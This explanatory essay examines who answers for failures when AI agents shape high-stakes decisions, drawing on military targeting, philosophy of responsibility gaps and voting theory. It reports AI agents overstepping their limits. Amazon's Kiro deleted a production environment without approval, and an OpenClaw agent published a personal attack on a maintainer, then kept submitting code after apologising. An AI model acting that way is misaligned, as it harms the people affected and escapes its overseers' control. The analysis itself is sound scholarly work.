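# Accountability when AI agents shape high-stakes decisions: who answers for failures and how they are investigated

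## What does it mean to answer for a failure when AI agents share the decision?

Accountability for AI-assisted decisions concerns who must explain a harmful outcome, and who must bear its consequences, when software made part of the decision. Armed forces, companies and public bodies now hand parts of serious decisions to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps and act through tools, such as databases or other programs, with little or no human direction between steps. Some agents work alone, while others pass work, information or decisions to one another in a multi-agent system. When the result is bad, a dozen people and several programs may have contributed, and none of them clearly made the decision. The question became pressing in 2026, after a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran (how far AI contributed remains in dispute), and after AI developers disclosed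 that summer that their agents had broken into real computer systems.

An invented case helps distinguish the concepts. An AI agent searches satellite images and intercepted messages and ranks a warehouse first on a list of possible targets. An analyst passes the list on, and a commander approves the strike. Families had moved into the warehouse a few weeks earlier, after the agent's newest image was taken, and the strike kills them.

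### Accountability needs someone entitled to ask

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 different conceptions of accountability. The most useful definition here comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body entitled to an account. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

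If the air force publishes a full report on the warehouse strike and does nothing more, Bovens counts that as transparency but not accountability, because no particular body gets to question anyone. Scholars disagree about whether it is accountability when an inquiry questions the commander but nothing can follow from its findings. Bovens sides with those who think the possibility of consequences is part of the definition, but he takes a broad view of what a consequence is. It can be public disgrace as well as a fine or a dismissal, and the forum need not impose it itself. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still prompt a parliament to do so.

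One actor may also face several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court would ask whether the strike was lawful, an inspector general whether the staff followed procedure, and a parliamentary committee whether the policy was sound. The forums' remedies also differ. Drawing on earlier work, Cranefield and Oren list four: correcting the failure, punishing those at fault, compensating the victims, and guaranteeing that it will not happen again.

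Cranefield and Oren think an AI agent can, up to a point, be the actor who is called to account. In their imaginary earthquake-relief mission, a supply robot arrives hours late and the human operator asks why it did not request a fresh aerial map. The robot replies that its rules allowed a request only when its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour. So the robot can inform and answer questions, but the "consequence" is a repair. Later, the operator's own order to postpone maintenance puts several drones out of action, and a supervisor calls the operator to account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is blunter about the law, stating that an AI agent cannot owe a duty, so the duty has to move to somebody else.

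### Responsibility, liability and traceability

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or credit. Under the usual test, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson sets out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. An executive who should have known that a certain kind of mistake was probable cannot be excused for failing to foresee a particular one. If everyone at headquarters knew that the image archive ran weeks behind, the commander's ignorance of the families is a weak excuse.

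People also use "responsible" in a forward-looking sense, to mean that a task is someone's to do. The analyst is responsible in this sense for checking the list, even if nothing has gone wrong. If something later goes wrong, an analyst who did every check the job called for and had no reason to suspect more was needed may deserve no blame, even though the duty was theirs.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty for it, and it can exist without moral fault. A legal system could make the state pay the families even if every individual had behaved reasonably. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that liability gives organisations a reason to take care, but no one learns from a penalty alone what would have kept the software from taking a dangerous shortcut. The organisation has to respond to its liability by setting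 up controls and record-keeping before the agent acts.

Those records supply traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how an output or action came about. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler's chapter on the ethics of military command, warns against confusing traceability with accountability. It also argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, so a system that logs what information it considered and which options it rejected can give a forum better evidence against a commander. That seems right for the agent's own steps. In the warehouse case, a good log would include the date of the image and the score the agent gave the building. It might not show why the analyst never questioned an old image, and it could not oblige the analyst to explain.

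These four things do not always occur together in practice. Filler notes that under US Navy Regulations, a captain who is asleep when a negligent collision occurs still answers for it. She is accountable because she is in command, but how much moral blame she deserves depends on how she trained and organised the crew. Conversely, the careless analyst may deserve plenty of blame but never have to answer to a forum.

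### Decision support and agents

A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The prominent military example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how image-recognition models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user can select one of these targets, see which nearby forces could strike it, and compare the options by measures such as time to strike.

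An agent differs in that it picks its own intermediate steps, such as which feeds to search and which leads to drop. It may still only make recommendations, as the one in the warehouse case does. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that calling such software "autonomous" causes trouble. Engineers mean that it runs without a prompt at each step. Philosophers in Kant's tradition mean that a being can give itself moral law, which no current AI system can do. A report that blames "autonomous behaviour" for a failure therefore seems to explain it but leaves out the people who set the agent's permissions.

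The US military is now deliberately giving agents a decision-support role. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, published an AI strategy that includes Agent Network, a project for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). The department announced the network's launch that June in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. It promised agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, and said the network does not autonomously select or strike targets.

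The US military already uses AI tools widely. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every US combatant command used Maven. By September the system had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. That figure indicates the system's reach, but not how many of those targets an AI model proposed. In logistics, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technologists working beside US Transportation Command's operators prototyped dozens of apps, including AI bots, during the same war. Army researchers are also experimenting with COA-GPT, a testbed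 in which soldiers direct planning agents by methods such as drawing on a shared map.

Oversight is struggling to keep up with the use of AI agents. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a Defense Department intelligence security official who is not directly affiliated with Agent Network. The official welcomed the freedom for staff to build their own agents but called tracking how each one performs a major challenge. Medsker and Virmani find that civilian organisations, too, are using agents in live computing infrastructure, clinical workflows and legal processes.

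### Why an approval does not settle who decided

Human involvement comes in degrees. A human "in the loop" must approve each action, while a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop a system that acts on its own. If the person does nothing, the first arrangement blocks the action and the second lets it go ahead, so a supervisor on the loop may end up answering for an omission that lasted a few seconds. With the least human involvement, people set the limits beforehand and nobody can intervene once the system is running.

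US policy allows more of this range than many people suppose. It is governed by Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention after activation. This includes systems that an operator can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, read the directive as mandating human involvement in all operational engagements. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says that no human-in-the-loop requirement exists, although officials and experts cite one. The wording favours Horowitz. According to the Department of Defense's summary, designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of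 human judgment over the use of force", and a commander could exercise that judgement when setting the limits, long before a particular shot. The vocabulary is still confusing, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating it. An agent that only ranks warehouses is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, because it does not engage targets.

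The warehouse strike had a human in the loop, and the commander formally made the decision. But the agent had already searched thousands of buildings and put a handful on the screen. Annett and Giordano argue that by ranking, framing and narrowing the options, an agent partly determines the decision before the human joins in, and that people question a fast and consistent system less as they get used to it. Speed makes this problem worse. US forces hit 1,000 targets, or about 42 an hour, in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That rate is a reason to ask how long anyone spent on a given strike, but it can't be used to tell, because different officers may have worked on targets in parallel and planners may have prepared many in advance.

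Medsker and Virmani name three requirements for a real approval: enough context to see why the agent proposes an action and whether anyone can reverse it, enough time to weigh that, and a power to refuse that the system itself enforces. They think most current arrangements offer little more than a checkbox. Their example is Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which was assigned to fix a defect in a cost-reporting service in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the production environment without asking anyone, and the resulting outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon had a two-person approval rule, but had written it for human engineers and never extended it to the agent. The company attributed the outage to user error, because an engineer's permissions were too broad.

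Medsker and Virmani see this as a moral crumple zone, the researcher M. C. Elish's term for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Amazon's explanation has some merit, since overly broad permissions are a human mistake, but it leaves out that somebody also chose to let an agent use an engineer's permissions without a second approval.

Filler would resist any suggestion that the agent decided. On this view, a commander who accepts a recommendation without questioning it has surrendered responsibility, and is no better than one who orders fire on an unverified report. Delegating execution does not delegate responsibility. This is a strong argument about who must answer for a failure, and a military can adopt it as a rule. But it does not show that the commander had the information or the time to decide otherwise, and moral responsibility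 depends on both.

### The problem of many hands

The commander and the analyst are only the most visible contributors to the decision. Thompson named the wider difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. Some have left by the time the harm occurs. Bovens writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In the warehouse case, the rule on how old an image may be could date from a committee that no longer exists.

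Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility for an organisation's failure. It can hold the organisation itself to account, which avoids having to identify individuals. It can make the person at the top answer for everything, as ministers do for their departments. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, though Bovens thinks this suits only special cases, such as small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is by far the fairest approach but requires the most evidence.

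Thompson wants forums to push that last approach much further than they usually do. The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" would clear every analyst on that shift, since any of them might have forwarded the list, and then nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Describing the outcome narrowly also helps, because somebody let out-of-date images feed a target list even if nobody in particular caused "the civilian toll of the air campaign".

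Thompson concedes that even after a forum has assigned all the individual blame it can find, the harm may still exceed the sum of the faults. The proposed remedy is to name people in advance whose job is to monitor how the organisation works and get defects fixed, so that someone is responsible for the next failure of the same type.

AI agents lengthen the chain of decisions behind a failure but cannot themselves bear blame. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers and becomes hard to attribute clearly. The paper leaves open whether responsibility should rest with the owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the agents. Formal theorists have a stricter notion, the responsibility void, for group outcomes that no single member is responsible for under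 a stated definition.

### Who may have to answer

Six roles recur in these disputes, though one body may fill two of them and a civilian case may have no commander.

| Party | Part in the warehouse case | What a forum might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the underlying model | Did it test the model on old or missing data, and disclose the limits? |
| Integrator | Connected the model to image archives and message feeds | Why did the agent not flag the age of the image? |
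| Deploying organisation | Put the agent into service, set its permissions and staffed the checks | Why did it think one analyst could check so many targets? |
| Operator | The analyst, who passed the list on | What could the analyst see, and how much time was there? |
| Commander | Approved the strike | What should the commander have known about the list? |
| State | Fielded the force and authorised the campaign | What will it investigate, change and pay for? |

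Regulators tend to look to the deploying organisation because it put the agent into use. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* also argues that the deployer is responsible for the deployment, of which the model is one component. However, *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports practitioners' view that deployers can find it difficult to keep human oversight over every agent and its decisions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the model provider, the suppliers of the surrounding software, the deployer and the human reviewer.

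Each of the six could have a respectable excuse. If they all do, and someone still ought to answer for the deaths but nobody can properly be made to, there is an accountability gap. Filler denies that AI inherently creates such gaps, and holds that when one occurs, an institution has chosen it, deliberately or through negligence.

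## Why might no person be responsible for what an AI system does?

Filler's view runs up against an argument that philosophers have debated for two decades. It holds that a gap can open even when everyone behaves well, because a machine that learns can do things its makers and users neither control nor foresee. The argument concerns blame in particular, and the literature calls the result a responsibility gap. It runs roughly as follows:

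1. People can fairly blame someone for a harm only if that person had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The conduct of a learning system can escape the control and foresight of everyone who made or used it.
3. Nobody can fairly blame the system itself.
4. So some of the harm that AI systems do is nobody's fault.
5. Somebody ought to be to blame for at least part of that harm.

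A harm can be nobody's fault without leaving a gap in responsibility, as when lightning kills someone. Some critics accept that a machine can also cause harm for which nobody is to blame, and dispute only that this leaves a gap.

### Machines that learn on the job

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. A manual describes what a device will do in normal use, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, though the "manual" may just be common knowledge. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the usual way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody has control. If a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole,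 society blames nobody and shares the cost.

In Matthias's next version of the example, the rover steers itself. It films the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses those records to avoid similar ground later. It still falls into a hole, but no command from the operator sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars. The same difficulty arises when an office lift that adapts to its building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The lift's maker may be able to prove that it will become efficient in the long run, but cannot predict what it will do on a particular morning. Such systems learn by trial and error while in use, so their designers have to allow them to make mistakes.

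Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to expect society to refuse to use these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same jobs. He concludes that morality and law have to deal with the responsibility gap to avoid blaming people unjustly.

Today's AI agents only partly fit this picture. Most run on a language model that its developer finished training before release, so they do not learn from experience quite as the rover does. But a neural network is opaque even after it stops learning. As Matthias points out, nobody can tell what it has learned by reading its internal weights, so testers have to infer this from its behaviour.

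### Sparrow's robot bomber

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war by imagining a robotic aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the military that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns for itself, the less its choices reflect their work. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander seems a better candidate, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target. Sparrow replies that this comparison treats a weapon that selects its own targets as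 merely inaccurate. If the machine is really choosing, the commander would answer for decisions made by someone or something else.

That leaves the machine, but Sparrow argues that we can only blame something we could punish, and can only punish something whose suffering would move us to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of human soldiers would achieve nothing. Sparrow expects robots to resemble child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but cannot bear the blame themselves.

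Sparrow also argues that somebody ought to be responsible. The least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. It is therefore unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. This conclusion applies to future machines, since Sparrow thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray.

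Sparrow argues that keeping a human in charge of the final decision does not fully solve the problem. A fighter pilot may depend on software that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame. The commander who approved the warehouse strike was in much the same position.

The argument depends heavily on the word "autonomous". Sparrow holds that when an agent acts autonomously, its actions come from its own ends, so nobody else is responsible for them. That is plausible for adult children, who can take the blame themselves, but much less so for a machine that cannot. If the robot's "choice" is a complicated process that nobody could predict in detail, it is hard to see why the artillery comparison fails.

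### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow write mostly about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that can be missing, and blame is only one of them.

Matthias described a culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and everyone has a legitimate excuse. One example is a crash involving a partly automated car. One company built the car, another supplied its digital systems, a third developed the machine learning, and other people's driving supplied some of the data. Public agencies set the standards and licensed the driver. Better conduct by someone involved might have prevented the crash, but no individual could reasonably have predicted it.

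A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain their conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis, for example, may be unable to explain it to her patient. The lack of an explanation is a loss to the patient even if the diagnosis is correct and nobody did anything wrong.

A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), in which private contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. The gap arises partly because discretion has moved from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, whom the public never meets.

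The fourth gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that her products' effects on privacy are not her concern. Military personnel may know that they must use an AI weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors. It is odd to group these cases with the car crash, because someone may be to blame in them. The manager, for example, is to blame for what follows if she ought to have known better.

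The distinctions matter when someone proposes a remedy. Software that explains its outputs might help the doctor, but an explanation that only a few experts can produce weeks later would not help the driver. A compensation fund that pays without proof of fault would help a victim of the crash, but no one would learn from it how to prevent the next crash.

### Do makers and users really lack control?

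Matthias sets a demanding standard for control. The maker of a lift might know that 97% of lifts operate close to their best performance, but Matthias argues that such statistics do not settle who is responsible, because they do not guarantee that a given lift will work.

People are routinely blamed for harms they could not have foreseen in detail. A drunk driver, for example, cannot foresee which pedestrian will step into the road. Thompson's executive, who should have known that a certain kind of mistake was likely, is in a similar position. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider a commander who consciously deploys an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians. They argue that the commander is culpable for the decision to deploy it, given enough knowledge and training. Filler agrees, and adds that nobody can ethically use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand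 in the setting where they use it.

Another critic, Johannes Himmelreich, disputes the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. His *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) defends the more general idea that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also thinks that Sparrow looked for a culprit in the wrong way. A military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many ranks, and Schulzke thinks it can do so for robots. Outside the military, Danaher notes in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some philosophers take the responsibility of animal trainers as their model.

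All this shrinks the gap considerably but doesn't close it. A commander's authority to launch a system is real control, and it justifies blame if the launch was reckless. But suppose the tests were thorough, the risk was low and the alternatives were worse, and the system still killed a family through a kind of failure nobody had seen before. Being in command may explain why the commander should answer questions about the deaths, but not why the commander deserves blame.

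Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to prevent such cases as far as possible through "meaningful human control", which sets two conditions. The people and machines together must respond to the relevant human reasons ("tracking"). For each relevant action, at least one person in the chain must also understand what the system can and cannot do, and know that they may have to answer for it ("tracing"). The warehouse strike would fail the tracing condition if nobody in the chain knew that the agent might rely on images several weeks old. These conditions are useful as a design rule, and when an organisation has ignored them, they also give grounds for blaming whoever deployed the system.

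### Could the machine take the blame?

Few writers would hold current AI systems themselves responsible. According to Danaher, the philosopher Christian List has suggested treating some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, which can bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. The comparison is limited because a company has money to lose and directors who can answer questions, whereas an AI agent has only what people choose to give it. Courts could take compensation for victims from a fund attached to the agent, but that would leave open whether anyone was at fault.

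### Is anything missing when nobody is to blame?

Daniel Tigard rejects the whole debate in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As Danaher summarises the argument, no gap arises whether or not we can trace a machine's conduct to a human. If we can, that human is responsible. If we cannot, there is no fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one.

The second half is too hasty. If a human analyst had chosen the warehouse from the same old images, the families would have had someone to confront. Giving that job to an agent may remove the only person they could fittingly have blamed, and they could reasonably object to that change even if they accept that no one is now to blame.

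Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more patient with the idea of such gaps, but argues that those who believe in them must first say when they occur and then explain why anyone should worry about them. The second demand is harder to meet than it looks. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller pointed out in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this as long as the builders took every reasonable precaution. They would accept robots on similar terms, if the risk to each person is as low as technology allows.

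Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, whereas engineers have settled it for bridges. They also object to letting technical experts set the threshold, because experts may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. They add that culpability matters in practice, because people who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. These are good reasons to keep responsibility gaps small, though stricter rules or insurance might achieve much the same.

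Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), thinks that Königs's position makes no sense, because a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved is like a calamity that bothers no one. That may be true of the word "gap", but Königs could call it an absence of blame and ask the same question.

In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are blameless and that blame for the rest is indirect, falling on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, we should worry instead about control gaps, where a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable because it does not control its own behaviour well enough. Veluwenkamp's later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), splits the concept of a responsibility gap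 into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Focusing on control is practical because a regulator can check whether a system is too dangerous before it hurts anyone, but this focus doesn't help the relatives of someone killed by an acceptably safe machine.

### Accepting responsibility beforehand, or doing without it

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but think that Sparrow missed an option. A person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, which they call a "blank check".

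Consent answers much of Sparrow's worry about treating the commander unfairly, because an officer who knew the terms and took the post anyway has less cause for complaint. But consent can't make someone guilty. If a general signs for a system and it fails in a way no one could have anticipated, the general is accountable but not culpable, and owes an explanation and perhaps a resignation, much as a captain does after a collision that happened while she slept. That accountability may be all a forum needs, and it gives the general a strong motive to find out what the system does before signing. The requirement of high standing matters because a junior analyst who signs for a system has probably been told to.

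Danaher takes nearly the opposite view and welcomes some gaps. The argument starts from tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and nothing the person does will satisfy both. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, fails someone whichever she picks. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by passing it to somebody else, or by making it and living with the result. Each response has drawbacks. Danaher thinks machines can reduce the drawbacks of passing the choice on, but only if people then accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome.

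Danaher claims this only for some cases, and admits that some designs would make tragic choices worse. The warehouse strike would not qualify, because the problem there was an out-of-date image rather than a moral dilemma. A better test case is a commander who must decide whether destroying a legitimate target justifies deaths that everyone expects. Filler also believes that such choices leave a moral stain however well the commander chooses, but concludes that the burden must stay with the human who decides to use force. The relatives' claim to an answer favours Filler's view here. That claim is weaker when a hospital has openly agreed on a rule for allocating ventilators and uses a machine to apply it, so that doctors do not have to choose at the bedside.

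### When blame lands on the wrong person

Madeleine Elish offers a rival view, that blame falls on the wrong person rather than on no one. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examined several high-profile accidents in complex automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone, as EPIC explains in introducing Elish's work, protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". This can happen by accident or by design. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a reposted Observer column, gives three examples of such operators: the staff operating the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane, and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

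An Uber car was driving itself when its sensing system failed and it ran over a pedestrian. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the legal process for relying on a narrow idea of control that focuses on the operator in the car. They would also examine the people who designed, regulated and managed the arrangement.

An investigator can tell the two diagnoses apart by asking whether anyone other than the operator could reasonably have prevented the harm. If so, the blame was only misplaced. In Amazon's Kiro outage, for instance, someone could have extended the two-person approval rule to the agent. If an honest search finds nobody, there is a responsibility gap. A gap can also lead to misplaced blame, because people who want a culprit and cannot find a deserving one may settle for a scapegoat.

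Medsker and Virmani argue that a mandatory human check can create a crumple zone in advance, because it gives the company both a legal defence and a person to blame. They also think Elish's account omits that operators quietly correct errors well before any accident, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. An operator's record of successful interventions can therefore mislead an inquiry, since it might show that the person had control or only that the system often needed correcting.

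### Can an arrangement make accountability impossible?

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 conditions that it claims rule out accountability "regardless of effort", drawn from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Some are familiar, such as opaque models and long supply chains. Others have received less attention. For example, the person formally in charge may have no authority to intervene, and knowledge of how a system works may fade as developers hand it over and models change. Two conditions came up only in the interviews. One is that the people building AI systems are often unaware of the professional standards that apply to them, and the other is the assumption that nobody can impose sanctions on an AI system.

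The argument for this claim draws on the philosopher John Searle. Being answerable is a status, like being a company director, and institutions give it to those they expect to be able to explain themselves, submit to judgement and face consequences. If no available actor can do these things, institutions have nobody to give the status to.

However, by "regardless of effort", Nguyen and colleagues mean that no effort will succeed while the existing configuration of people, systems and institutions persists. Accountability may become possible if that configuration changes, so "effort" here excludes much of what a reformer would want to try, such as new rules or different incentives. The paper places the conditions on a continuum. Naming a responsible person inside a company is possible now, and reforms would address most other conditions, though powerful actors may resist them. Accountability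 is impossible under any arrangement only at the far end, because an AI system cannot experience punishment or remorse. This is close to Sparrow's point about the machine, and it does not show that no human can be held accountable. One interviewee compared AI to a dog whose owner is sued when it bites someone.

The paper's main case involves OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal AI agents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. A volunteer maintainer rejected it, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent. The agent later posted an apology but immediately went on submitting code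 to other projects, which illustrates that an agent's apology may mean little.

Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of their 20 conditions in this case. The high total partly reflects a few questions that would get the same answer for any current AI system, including whether it is a legal person and whether it can learn from consequences as a person does. They also acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system and relied on three public sources. The operator was missing, and the agent had been running without registration. A law could require registration, so this part of the problem came from the rules in force at the time.

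Where accountability really is impossible, Nguyen and colleagues recommend that governments either make a human liable regardless of fault or restrict the use of such systems. Liability without fault would compensate victims, but it would not answer Matthias's question about blame. In 2007, Sparrow favored restriction for robot weapons.

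## How does responsibility get lost among many agents and many people?

Much of the philosophical debate is about machines that nobody can predict. Responsibility can also be lost in a group whose members are all predictable, even a panel of three, because of how the group combines their work.

### A strike that every assessor would have refused

Suppose a headquarters carries out a strike only if the site is military, the data are current and the expected civilian harm is acceptable. Three assessors, who could be people or AI agents, decide by majority vote whether each condition is met.

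| Assessor | Is the site military? | Are the data current? | Is the harm acceptable? | Would this assessor strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

Every test passes, so the strike goes ahead. If the headquarters had asked the assessors whether to strike, all three would have refused. Kornhauser and Sager described the same pattern in court cases in 1986, and theorists now call it the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) gives a version in which most judges believe there was a valid contract and most believe the defendant broke it, but most find the defendant not liable because few judges believe both.

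Multi-agent systems are prone to this problem because their designers often split a decision into separate checks. A commander who sees that all three checks passed can't tell that nobody on the panel favoured the strike. Asking each assessor for an overall verdict as well would expose the conflict, though somebody would still have to decide whether the checks or the verdicts take priority.

### Who could have stopped it?

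In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count a person as responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, that person had a way to prevent it no matter what everyone else did. This strict test is one reading of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's formula that a person is responsible for an act "only if he could have done otherwise".

Now suppose the three assessors vote simultaneously on the strike itself and approve it 3 to 0. If any one of them had voted no, the strike would still have passed 2 to 1. None of them could have prevented it alone, so none is individually responsible, and the result is a responsibility void. Under the strict test, a 2 to 1 vote also leaves a void, because no assessor can guarantee a refusal when both colleagues might vote yes.

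A looser test holds the other votes fixed. After a 2 to 1 vote, it makes both members of the majority responsible, because either could have reversed the result. After a 3 to 0 vote, nobody is responsible under this test still, so adding a supporter removes responsibility from everyone. This odd result is a reason to prefer measures that give each voter a degree of responsibility.

The looser test also has an awkward result for the panel in the table. All three assessors are responsible under it, because A could have blocked the strike by voting that the site was not military, and B and C had similar options. But A believed the site was military and could have stopped the strike only by voting against that honest judgement, and failing to do so is a poor basis for blame.

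Responsibility is diffused when several people are responsible at once, which is the opposite of a void. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) give the example of two factories on a river whose fish die only if both pollute. Both factories are responsible because either could have saved the fish, but each can blame the other.

One procedure can produce both problems. To launch a US Minuteman II missile, the president must give the order and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. The keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. All three people are responsible for a launch, because any of them could have stopped it. But if the country is under attack and no missile is launched, nobody is responsible, because no one person could have ensured a launch.

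A group can be responsible for an outcome even when no individual member is. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) distinguishes the requirement that some group be responsible for every bad outcome from the stronger requirement that some individual be. In the 3 to 0 vote, any two assessors could have blocked the strike by acting together. A forum could therefore reasonably hold the panel to account as a body, which is one of the routes Bovens describes, even though it cannot single out a member.

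### The price of leaving no void

Naumov and Tao prove that, for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure never leaves a responsibility void if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, however events unfold, one person can at some point secure either answer alone. It need not be the same person every time.

One half of the proof is that somebody who could have forced either answer could have prevented whichever one the group reached. The other half starts at the first point in the procedure where anyone can force an outcome, say a yes. Nobody else can force a no at that point, because the two guarantees would contradict each other. If the person who can force a yes cannot also force a no, the group can reach a yes that nobody ever had the power to prevent. To rule that out, the first person able to force one answer must be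 able to force both.

In one example, a dean can settle a question alone or refer it to a committee of three. The committee members vote by secret ballot and are never individually responsible. The dean is always responsible, even for the committee's decision, because the dean could have decided alone. A commander who may approve a strike or pass the decision to a panel is in the same position, which fits Filler's view that delegating a decision does not remove responsibility for it.

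The drawback is that one person's mistake can be enough to cause a failure. Colleagues can advise the commander but cannot reliably overrule them at every stage, and a military may have introduced a panel to avoid giving one person so much power.

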